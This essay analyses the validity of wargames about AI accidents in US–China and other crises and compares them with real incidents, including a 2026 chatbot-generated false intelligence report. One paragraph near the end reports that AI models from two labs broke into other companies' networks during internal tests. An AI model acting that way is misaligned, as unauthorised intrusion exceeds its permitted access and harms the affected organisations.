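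A smaller study could test the conclusion of the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play that nobody would believe a government that blamed an algorithm. American participants would draft messages to Beijing after an accident, and the organisers would vary whether each came with an apology, sensor records, an offer of a joint investigation or a promise to withdraw the weapon. Each Chinese participant would rate nine messages for credibility, much as Lushenko's officers rated nine weapons. One meeting would produce about 135 ratings, enough to find large differences between kinds of evidence. The two delegations could then swap roles.

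The same ratings would test language models as stand-ins. Before the meeting, researchers could tell a model that it was a Chinese officer and have it rate the messages. If its ratings were far from those of the Chinese participants, researchers would have little reason to let it play China.

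## Whether players choose as real leaders would

Even a Chinese officer playing China would not face the real consequences of a bad decision. Researchers call this a problem of external validity, the extent to which an exercise's results hold outside it. They disagree about how serious it is, partly because they disagree about what exercises are for.

### Experiments or rehearsals

Some political scientists use wargames as experiments to test claims about behaviour. Nuclear crises are rare and governments keep many of the records secret, so researchers who want more cases have to create them. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games suit this purpose because players behave much as people do in real decisions. According to Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, their reasons are that games absorb people more than surveys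 do, players can be experienced officials, they argue with one another as real advisers do, and they face the consequences of their decisions.

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) takes the same position. According to the ISODARCO slides, experimental games should make it easier to find causes, repeat results and apply them to other cases. RAND had tried the idea by 1990. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a crisis game that researchers could rerun after changing a key variable.

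The best argument for experiments is that they measure differences between groups, and a distortion cancels out if it is about equal in both groups. Suppose players order a strike 60 percent of the time when they know little about a rival's AI and 40 percent of the time when they know a lot. If real leaders would strike 30 and 10 percent of the time, the game greatly overstates the use of force but correctly measures the effect of ignorance, at 20 percentage points. But if real leaders would never strike in that situation, both of their rates would be zero and ignorance would have no effect on their decisions.

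Many professional wargamers think that expecting a game to predict leaders' choices asks too much of it. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, wrote as chairman of the Naval War College's wargaming department that a game can indicate what might happen and which causes might matter, but can never predict. Engineers can trust a calculation about a bridge because the formulas and materials are well understood, but wargame designers do not know all the factors that matter in war, so they cannot be sure they have left out only the unimportant ones. This problem is especially serious for AI crises, because designers have few real cases to copy. Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, called wargames "revelatory and indicative, not predictive and prescriptive".

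On this view an analyst should study a game as a historian studies a battle, asking why the players decided as they did and what followed. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, a guide to the ways wargames fail, say that analysis should yield "issues raised, not lessons learned". Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), current wargamers at the Naval War College, agree. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, they compare the demand for statistics to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They also quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that games before the Second World War had prepared the US Navy for everything Japan did except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz credited the number of players and the many ways they had fought the war. His explanation supports playing many games, because a navy that rehearses enough different wars will probably rehearse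 something close to the real one, but it gives little reason to trust any single game.

The best argument for this second use is that some of what a game uncovers does not depend on whether players resemble leaders. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues themselves advise researchers to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. Tecott thinks this understates what the method can do, because someone who knows what causes a behaviour should be better at predicting it, at least in terms of probability. She also calls it a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would with cities and millions of lives at risk. Whether that leap is too large depends on how the game differs from a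 real crisis, and in which direction each difference shifts players' choices.

### Missing stakes, bored players and a short clock

Rubel finds that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with lives at stake. No subordinate protests when they put ships in danger, and because the game ends, they don't need to save anything for afterward. In Cold War games, American players often lost their amphibious groups, the ships that carry landing forces, by leaving them in exposed positions.

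But some of the stakes missing from a game would push a real leader towards force. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were told that 26 people had died in Los Angeles, but they did not have to face the victims' families, television cameras or voters. Real leaders are restrained more than players by the fear of losing a fleet, but they are also pushed harder towards force by public anger. If an AI accident kills a rival's people, fear of losses probably matters more to the side whose weapon misfired, and public anger to the side whose people died.

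Boredom pushes players towards force more consistently. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players like to "stir things up", and that players who feel they have no control do the same. Players who have set aside an afternoon for a wargame may also be disappointed by a ceasefire in the first half hour.

RAND ran something like a test of these effects in the 1950s, when two of its divisions built rival Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives.

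| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | From a few days to four weeks |
| Players' task | Jointly manage 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities | Act as the government of the United States, the Soviet Union or a European country |
| Limits on moves | Fixed rules and quantities | Anything that referees thought plausible |
| Information | Players could see one another's boards | Moves were secret, and referees could leak them |
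| Nuclear weapons | Used in several games, once as an opening move | Never used |

The mathematicians set fixed losses for a hydrogen bomb attack. In the standard case of a first strike, the target lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its forces. In one game the American and Soviet players bombed each other early, and the Middle East player then occupied both countries. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in lectures and publications became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

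*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions and so restrained them. That is plausible, but the games also differed in almost every other way. The social scientists recruited regional specialists and, for the last round, three senior diplomats. Their Soviet team chose a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the American team little reason to consider nuclear weapons. There were also only a handful of games of each kind.

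People played both games, so the contrast is not evidence about computer players, although one of the mathematicians, Olaf Helmer, thought of a player as "something like an analogue computer" who reacts to whatever the model supplies. RAND later built machine-controlled players. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, wanted them because software makes the reasons for a move explicit and repeatable.

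Later players also took the role-playing format seriously. Davison brought it to MIT as a visiting professor, and the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it for his own games there. Of 77 participants in the MIT games, 50 described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Thomas Schelling, quoted by Schneider and colleagues, recalled players who came to see a game as real, or as one that "could be real". In RAND's later rounds, players took days or weeks to become this immersed. A two-hour session with a slide deck probably falls between the two RAND games, so its players are likely to be somewhat too ready to use force.

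A two-hour exercise gives players less time to discard their first ideas than leaders would have in a crisis lasting a week. If the real crisis would last ten minutes, players who are rested and can talk calmly for two hours will look wiser than leaders would be. Discussion exercises therefore tend to make very short crises, the kind the speed argument is about, look safer than they would be.

Organisers can also distort time by rushing decisions. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, American commanders had to act quickly in the first exchanges or suffer catastrophic losses. A few experts working for the organisers played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, promptly approved everything. The commanders struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The official conclusion was that fast, networked command was very valuable. Rubel, who watched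 the game, thought it could not support that conclusion because its president and cabinet had behaved so unrealistically.

### Staff in place of presidents

Presidents seldom have time for exercises, so advisers, retired officials and analysts play their roles. Weuve and colleagues observe that people playing far above their own rank tend to focus on the kinds of decisions they already know. A young naval analyst playing the defence secretary will talk about where to send destroyers when the question is whether to fight. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador can reasonably play the president, but a junior lieutenant probably cannot.

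The best evidence on how seniority affects players' choices concerns nuclear weapons. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines the records of 26 political-military games that diplomats, officers and civilian strategists played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two games, when American troops faced serious defeat, and regretted it afterwards. Senior players were more reluctant than less senior ones. They feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better, and they rarely argued that nuclear use was immoral.

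The gap between senior and other players suggests that an exercise full of junior analysts, like RAND's third Robot Insurgency session, tends to favour force. The evidence is indirect, because Pauly worked from old records and could not randomly assign people of different rank to the same scenario. His senior players were also advisers, and recommending a strike is easier than ordering one. Surveys of the public call for the same caution. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* notes that scholars have begun to doubt whether ordinary Americans share a norm against nuclear use, but also that ordinary Americans do not make the decision.

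Group pressure in an exercise may resemble group pressure in government fairly closely. In the cyber and nuclear game by Schneider and colleagues, one player wrote of being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Such groups restrain their most aggressive member, as a cabinet might, but they will become more aggressive if their most persuasive member is a hawk.

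Pressure from outside the group is harder to judge. Weuve and colleagues warn that players change their behaviour when officials from their own service or agency are watching, and may be unwilling to go against its norms. American officials are expected to favour keeping a human in the loop. Some of the near-unanimous support for human approval in the Taiwan games may therefore reflect that expectation, and the same people might delegate more to machines in private during a war.

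### Menus and scripts

A list of options shows players what their hosts consider reasonable. It also biases the result towards whatever kind of option fills most of the list. On the second form in the game by Lamparth and colleagues, 12 of the 14 available responses counted as aggressive. In the cyber and nuclear game, 115 teams each wrote a plan and chose from 16 listed actions. Some teams had a weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system. In the second of two crises, a full invasion by an enemy that was considering a nuclear strike, slightly more than 30 percent of the teams without such a weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. A list evidently does not stop players from adding an option they badly want, but it may keep them from thinking of others.

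No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and about 9 percent did in the second. The rate in the second crisis was 21 percent among teams that had the cyberweapon and were themselves safe from attack, 11 percent among teams that had it but were also vulnerable, and zero among teams without it. Having the weapon seems to have encouraged teams to think they could disarm the enemy.

Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, but many loosened control over the weapons by giving junior commanders authority to launch or by handing the launch decision to machines. One team planned "dead hand orders", which would cause retaliation even if the leaders could no longer command it. This is in tension with Singer's claim that no leader would give such a decision to software. Players in the Taiwan games wanted human approval when it made them slightly less efficient,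 but here keeping people in charge might have meant losing the ability to retaliate at all.

The game probably overstates how readily a government would automate its missiles, though, because teams did not face the consequences of their choices. To make teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues gave them no live opponent and did not work out what their decisions would lead to. A team that automated its missiles never had to learn that they had launched by mistake, which made the choice look less risky. The game also lacks one of the features that, according to Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, make wargames realistic. RAND's mathematicians had the same problem in the 1950s, when Robert Specht saw that a realistic game was hard to repeat and a repeatable one was too simple.

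Scripts are a more obvious source of bias. Rubel explains that when a game's course depends on umpires, the organisers may decide which situation they need next and then work backwards to a plausible way of reaching it. An enemy who escalates whatever the players do, as Purple State did in the CSIS experiment, will probably draw harsher responses than a rival who might back down. Rubel has seen players lose interest and make careless decisions when they were forbidden sensible moves.

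Many organisers want to teach as well as study, and the two aims call for different scripts. Tecott points out that someone who wants players to leave with a healthy fear of nuclear escalation will design a different game from someone who wants to measure how often it occurs. Exercises meant to alert officials to AI accidents are designed to teach, so their scripts tend to overstate escalation.

### Sponsors and unpublished games

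Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed its plan in a wargame. The umpires restored a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends them because the dice had produced a hit that was very unlikely for bombers attacking in level flight. He thinks the real error was the planners' response when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during their attack on the island, as they later did. The planners set the question aside because their plan relied on surprise and they had no time to write another.

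Rubel calls such uncomfortable results "whispers" and doubts that a sponsor can notice them in its own game. Contractors hoping for more work have a reason not to insist on them. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, he suggested creating a wargaming inspector general to observe major military games and report on them.

The direction of this bias depends on who is paying. A navy that has just bought an autonomous weapon would like to see it behave safely, while an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI would like its exercise to be frightening. Either can favour the result it wants through its choice of scenario, without cheating. Findings that embarrass the sponsor are therefore more credible than findings that please it. If the Taiwan game's designers wanted to warn about AI, the deaths in the game suited their purpose, but the finding that the weapon's accuracy had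 no effect did not help anyone's campaign.

Selective publication is harder to correct for, because readers cannot see what is missing. The ISODARCO slides criticise organisers for withholding their data and treating game designs as intellectual property. Governments choose which old games to declassify, and a think tank is more likely to write up a session that ended in war than one that ended with an early phone call. The public record therefore probably overrepresents dramatic AI exercises, although government games that alarmed their sponsors may also be missing.

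### The SIGMA games

Players' choices can sometimes be compared with what leaders later did. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of games called SIGMA about the conflict in Southeast Asia. Unusually, the players included people who would help make the real decisions, among them National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, the air force general Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the 1964 games, bombing North Vietnam did not make its leaders give up the war in the South, and the American side was drawn towards sending ground troops. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and landed marines the same month. By 1968 it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, and North Vietnam had not given up.

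The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), an invitation to replay the games, calls them a "chillingly accurate forecast" of how the war might go. They are the strongest argument for taking exercises seriously, since the players judged correctly how a determined enemy would respond to gradual pressure. But leaders who had played through a failure then ordered something very like it, which is a reason to doubt that officials will avoid an AI disaster because they have rehearsed one.

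One famous success is weak evidence that wargames can predict events, however. People remember SIGMA because the war went the way the game suggested. A fair test would take every crisis game the Joint Staff ran in that decade, record what each implied, and count the hits and misses. Even that test would be flawed, because a game that persuaded a president not to bomb would have prevented the events that could have proved it right.

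### Why no exercise can say how likely an accident is

The chance in any year of a war that begins with an AI failure during a crisis is roughly a product of three numbers:

yearly chance of war ≈ crises per year × chance that AI fails in a crisis × chance that the failure leads to war

In an exercise with a scripted accident, the organisers write both the crisis and the AI failure into the scenario, so the results don't show how likely either is. Suppose that 10 of 40 teams end up at war. If a lethal AI failure during a great-power crisis happens once in ten years, the yearly chance of a war starting this way is 2.5 percent. If it happens once in 200 years, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

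The one-in-four figure is uncertain because it comes from a single script with one rival. Designers usually choose a crisis that is hard to escape, since an easy one would teach little, so the average real failure is probably less dangerous than the one in the game.

Adding up the results of many exercises does not help. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a result the more often it appeared in different games. Because organisers kept inviting the same senior experts, this method counted their opinions repeatedly. He also imagines two games in which several ships of the same class sink. One game tested the ships' defences, but in the other the umpires sank them to see how commanders would handle the reports. Counting both as evidence that the ships are vulnerable would be a mistake. Likewise, if organisers script an AI weapon's misfire in five exercises, the repetition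 is not evidence that such weapons are prone to misfire. Players used nuclear weapons in 8 percent of Pauly's games and 9 percent of the plans for Schneider's second crisis, but the similarity means little because the scenarios, players and questions were all different.

Forecasting is a more direct way to estimate a probability than a tabletop exercise, but forecasters also need a starting scenario. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) wrote crises set in 2029 to study whether forecasting can help assess the danger of nuclear escalation. In one, a Chinese missile brings down a Japanese airliner during an allied air exercise. An estimate that starts from such a scenario does not measure how likely the scenario is. Estimating how often AI systems fail requires testing them and examining the record of real automated errors.

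### How to read an after-action report

In an invented example that combines these points, a think tank runs an exercise called Baltic Spark for a company that sells software for monitoring military AI. A NATO drone boat mistakes a Russian patrol vessel for an attacker and sinks it, killing 30 sailors. Each group of 12 players, acting as NATO ambassadors, picks three responses from a list of ten. In the second turn, Russia closes part of the Baltic Sea to shipping. Every group chooses a military response, so the report's main finding is that an AI accident could take NATO to the brink of war.

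The questions below draw on those that *Wargame Pathologies* gives to designers, and on the biases described above.

| Question | Answer for Baltic Spark | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided that the accident would happen and how the rival would react? | The organisers wrote both beforehand. | The exercise is no evidence of how often drone boats misfire or what Russia would do. |
| What did players decide, as opposed to say? | Each group made three choices; the rest is discussion. | Nine choices support the headline. |
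| What would players have chosen at random? | Seven of the ten options are military, so three random picks include at least one 119 times in 120. | The headline was almost certain before anyone arrived. |
| Who played? | Thirty analysts, four officers and two former ministers. | The groups were probably readier to use force than ambassadors would be. |
| Did any group play without the accident? | No. | Nobody can tell whether the accident changed the choices. |
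| Could restraint have paid off? | No. Russia closed the sea whatever the players did. | The exercise cannot show whether restraint works. |
| Who paid, and who approved the text? | The software company paid and reviewed the draft. | The findings that suit it least deserve the most attention. |
| How many sessions did the organisers hold? | They held five and described three. | The other two may have ended differently. |

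The players' reasons for their choices also matter. Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College, one of the contributors to *Wargame Pathologies*, estimated that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it at once. If the Baltic Spark groups chose "raise the readiness of air defences" because they feared a Russian reprisal, the headline misrepresents a precaution as a step towards war.

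The headline result shows only that three groups, made up mostly of analysts, included at least one military measure in their responses to a deadly accident. But an appendix might mention that a player asked who could order the remaining drone boats back to port, and nobody in any session knew, because the manufacturer held the codes. That finding would need no statistics and would not depend on whether analysts think like ambassadors, and NATO could check it with a few phone calls.

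## What real crises with automated errors show

In a real crisis, unlike in Baltic Spark, nobody plans the accident, the officials who respond to it face the consequences, and the rival government makes its own decisions. Real cases are therefore a useful check on what players did in exercises, although historians cannot rerun a crisis with one feature changed. Few cases involve both a machine's error and two nuclear powers, and one of them became public in September 2026.

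### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot and was false, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, their article for CNN. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relay the sequence that CNN's sources described:

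1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapon components.
3. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
4. Commanders took the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed boarding teams got ready.
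5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The officials caught the error at almost the last point when stopping would waste only fuel. The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because readers have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer laid out as an intelligence report looks as if people have already checked it. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them.

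Almost all of this rests on people who spoke to CNN anonymously.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military prepared to intercept the ship | Four people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were getting ready to board | Two of CNN's sources |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One source |
| The ship was carrying something harmless | None; CNN could not find out what the cargo was |
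| The government accepts the account | None; the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN |

The closest thing to an official response came from Congress, where Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. The three are the leading Democrats on the Senate panels that oversee intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) quotes their letter, which mentions an operation "driven by potential AI-hallucination". Members of these panels can see classified material, but the senators cited public reports, so the letter is not a second source for the story. They also asked whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

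One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done after a boarding. The Maritime Executive makes a more modest claim, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the error could have led to human extinction.

An older dispute suggests that the outcome can be milder. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea while the governments argued. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, then searched it in port and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and the affair caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting.

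However, China had agreed to the search of the Yinhe, and no armed Americans boarded it. In 2026 a boarding would have taken place during a war, and a frightened crew member or a nervous marine could have fired. Even then, a war between the United States and China would have started only if Beijing had answered with force, and we can't tell from the error whether it would have.

### Earlier errors in 1983, 1999 and 2001

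Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. A missile would need about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system, though he later said he had not been certain. Washington did not know about the warning, so it did not react. It is uncertain how close the error came to causing a war, because Soviet leaders might well have waited for their ground radars to confirm the attack.

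**The Belgrade embassy.** On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, but the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. An officer had estimated the agency's position from street numbers, and the databases used to identify protected sites still listed the embassy's old address. Planners had days to check the target, and one intelligence officer raised doubts, but the mission went ahead. Many Chinese believed the attack was deliberate. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts and rejected the American explanation. President Clinton apologised, and the two governments later agreed on payments to the victims' families and for the damaged buildings.

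On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. Although the collision took seconds, the governments had days to respond. American officials said their plane had been flying straight on autopilot and blamed the fighter for coming too close. China said the larger plane had swerved. Beijing held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador signed a letter that called the United States "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. The wording allowed Beijing to present the letter as an apology and Washington to deny admitting fault for the collision.

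These cases differ in how much machines contributed to the error. In 1983 a computer raised a false alarm by itself. In Belgrade, a person's mistaken estimate and outdated records led to a precise strike that killed three people. The Hainan collision is the weakest match, since it was a flying accident and no software is known to have failed. It belongs here because it is one of the few military accidents between the United States and China that killed someone and left both governments to decide what to do next.

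It can be hard to settle whether a machine or a person was at fault, even after an investigation. The senators' letter also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, Iran, an error much like the one in Belgrade. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike, which killed more than 150 people at an elementary school. If Americans disagree about AI's role in their own strike, a rival government has even less reason to accept Washington's account of such a strike.

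### How the exercises' patterns compare

| Pattern in the exercises | 1983 warning | 1999 embassy | 2001 collision | 2026 ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint after an accident | Not tested; nobody died | Yes, by both governments | Yes, by both governments | Not tested; nobody died |
| Response depends on the rival's reaction | Not tested; the US did not know | Fits; Chinese anger brought apologies and payments | Fits; China held the crew, and the US changed its wording | Not tested; no contact at sea |
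| People keep control of force | Yes, and an officer rejected the computer's warning | Yes, but people approved the wrong target | A person flew the fighter; the US plane was on autopilot | Yes, but commanders acted on a false report |
| Mistaken attribution | The system blamed the US for an attack that never happened | China knew who had struck but doubted it was a mistake | Each side blamed the other | The error was about cargo, not about who had acted |

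Only two cases provide evidence about restraint after a deadly accident, because the 1983 and 2026 errors killed nobody. Both are consistent with the restraint that the cautious teams seem to have shown in Hoover's Taiwan game. The Belgrade bombing is the closest real case to that game, because an American weapon killed Chinese citizens by mistake and the American side had time to plan its response.

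Washington apologised for the error, investigated it, sent an envoy to Beijing to explain it, and paid compensation. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. The second form in Hoover's game includes none of these steps, though they ended the closest real case. Leaving them out will probably make a peaceful ending seem less available than it is.

Hoover's teams also responded to China's posture. American leaders in 1999 and 2001 also paid close attention to what Beijing wanted, down to the wording of a letter. But China stopped short of force both times, so there is no real case of an escalating China for comparison. Without one, it is unclear whether American restraint depended on China's behaviour or would have lasted anyway.

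### Why human control caught some errors late

Hoover's players wanted a person to approve each shot, and in all four cases people kept control of the use of force, with mixed results. Petrov stopped a false warning from going further, while the officials who planned the Belgrade strike approved it over a colleague's doubts. In the ship case, an analyst, the report's readers and the commanders who prepared the boarding all had a chance to question the chatbot's conclusion, but they missed the error, and it was caught only when other officials looked at the evidence.

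Petrov had the least time and did best, which is awkward for the view that speed is the main danger. What he had was a reason to doubt the machine. The arithmetic of rare events explains why such doubt is sensible. Suppose that one suspicious ship in 100 really carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot recognises 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. When it raises an alarm, the probability that the alarm is correct is

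(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

A tool that is wrong about only one harmless ship in 100 would therefore be wrong in about half of its alarms. If only one ship in 10,000 carried such cargo, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be correct. Nobody has published these rates for the chatbot in the ship case, and the analyst may have had other reasons for suspicion. But the calculation shows why a report of something very unusual should be checked even when it comes from an accurate machine. Petrov reasoned in roughly this way when he noticed that five missiles made no sense as a first strike.

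It also shows how a false report can defeat the safeguard that Hoover's players chose. An officer who must approve each shot can stop a weapon that has picked a harmless fishing boat if he can see the boat, but an officer who approves a boarding because an intelligence report says the ship carries nuclear components cannot see the cargo. Rebecca Hersman has a similar fear, that bad data could mislead the people who decide on a strike. The exercises have tested this problem far less than misfires.

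Exercise organisers could cheaply test whether teams question a finding more when they know AI produced it. They could give every team the same polished intelligence report and ask whether to board the ship, but tell only a random half that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If the informed teams asked for the underlying evidence much more often, labelling AI-generated findings would be worthwhile. If they did not, a label would be a weak safeguard, and armed forces would need a compulsory check by a second person. The senators want standards strict enough that no intelligence report contains an AI error, which no label or check could guarantee.

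Pressure for speed may make such checks harder to keep. Schuler reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the American military "AI-first", including a plan to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Pentagon's principles also require its AI to be reliable and its staff to exercise appropriate judgement, but the senators complain that the strategy treats such requirements as obstacles. This pressure is weaker than that of competing with a rival's machines, but it has the same effect on the person whose job is to slow things down and read the evidence.

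None of the four cases tests the core of the speed argument, a flash war between automated systems on both sides. In 1983 only the Soviet warning system was involved, and in 2026 China had no part in the operation. The cases are therefore evidence against the idea that having little time to decide always leads to disaster, but they do not show what happens when automated systems on both sides interact under that time pressure.

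### Doubt about intent, and doubt about the culprit

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know who had attacked, but governments in real crises mostly did. China knew at once whose bombs had hit its embassy in 1999, and China and the United States both knew whose aircraft had collided. They disputed whether the act was deliberate, or whose fault it was. China did not believe the United States when it blamed the embassy bombing on a map. The experts in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play expected the same problem with AI, and concluded that nobody would believe a government that blamed an algorithm.

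China disbelieved the American explanation for the bombing of its Belgrade embassy, but the two countries did not go to war. China had no forces in the fighting in Yugoslavia, was much weaker than the United States, and was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization. A Chinese government that disbelieved an American explanation during a blockade of Taiwan would have its forces in place and much more at stake.

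A channel for reporting incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, is useful only if someone answers. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton until 14 May, a week after the Belgrade bombing. A leader who is furious, or who needs to look furious to his own public, may choose not to answer.

Doubt about who is responsible matches events outside the armed forces better than military ones. Biddle recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Because the public learned who was responsible from the companies that ran the tests, the disclosures are poor evidence of how fast a victim could have worked it out alone. A government that found intruders in its port computers during a crisis would have to respond, and could not count on a rival's laboratory to admit responsibility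 first.

### What four peaceful endings can show

All four cases ended without war, which may seem to support those who think people will manage crises. The arithmetic is less encouraging. If each error of this kind had a probability p of causing a war, the chance that all four would end peacefully is

(1 − p)⁴

If one in four errors led to a war between nuclear powers, a rate any government would find intolerable, the chance of four peaceful endings in a row would still be about 32 percent. The record becomes surprising only at a much higher rate, such as one in two, where that chance falls to about 6 percent.

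Even this calculation is too generous because the four cases are not a random sample. Writers remember 1983 and the Chinese ship as near misses, which by definition did not end in war. Historians would record an error that caused a war as the start of that war, and a nuclear war might leave no one to record the error.

In 1964, American leaders acted on such an error. On 4 August, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. Their sonar operators had probably heard the ships' own noise, and within hours the commander on the scene sent a message that cast doubt on the reports. President Johnson still ordered air strikes that night, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Senior officials were rehearsing that war in the SIGMA games the same year.

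Like the analyst's report in 2026, the destroyers' reports were false, and somebody questioned them before the operation. In 1964, however, the doubts did not stop the strikes. Leaders already wanted to show resolve, there had been a real attack two days earlier, and a report of a second one fitted what they expected. North Vietnam also had no nuclear weapons to make them hesitate. If a false report about China arrived during a standoff over Taiwan, American leaders might be in a similar mood, but they would face a rival that could do them far more damage. The record does not show whether their mood or the danger would matter more.

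Errors that officials catch early are also missing from the count, because few people hear of them. The Soviet authorities kept the 1983 alarm secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. The ship case became public within months only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. If armed forces catch most false reports before any aircraft takes off, the average error is less dangerous than the famous cases suggest. If the inspectors general grant the senators' request and publish a count of the errors, including those that led to nothing, researchers would have a better estimate of how often AI fails in military use than any exercise can provide.
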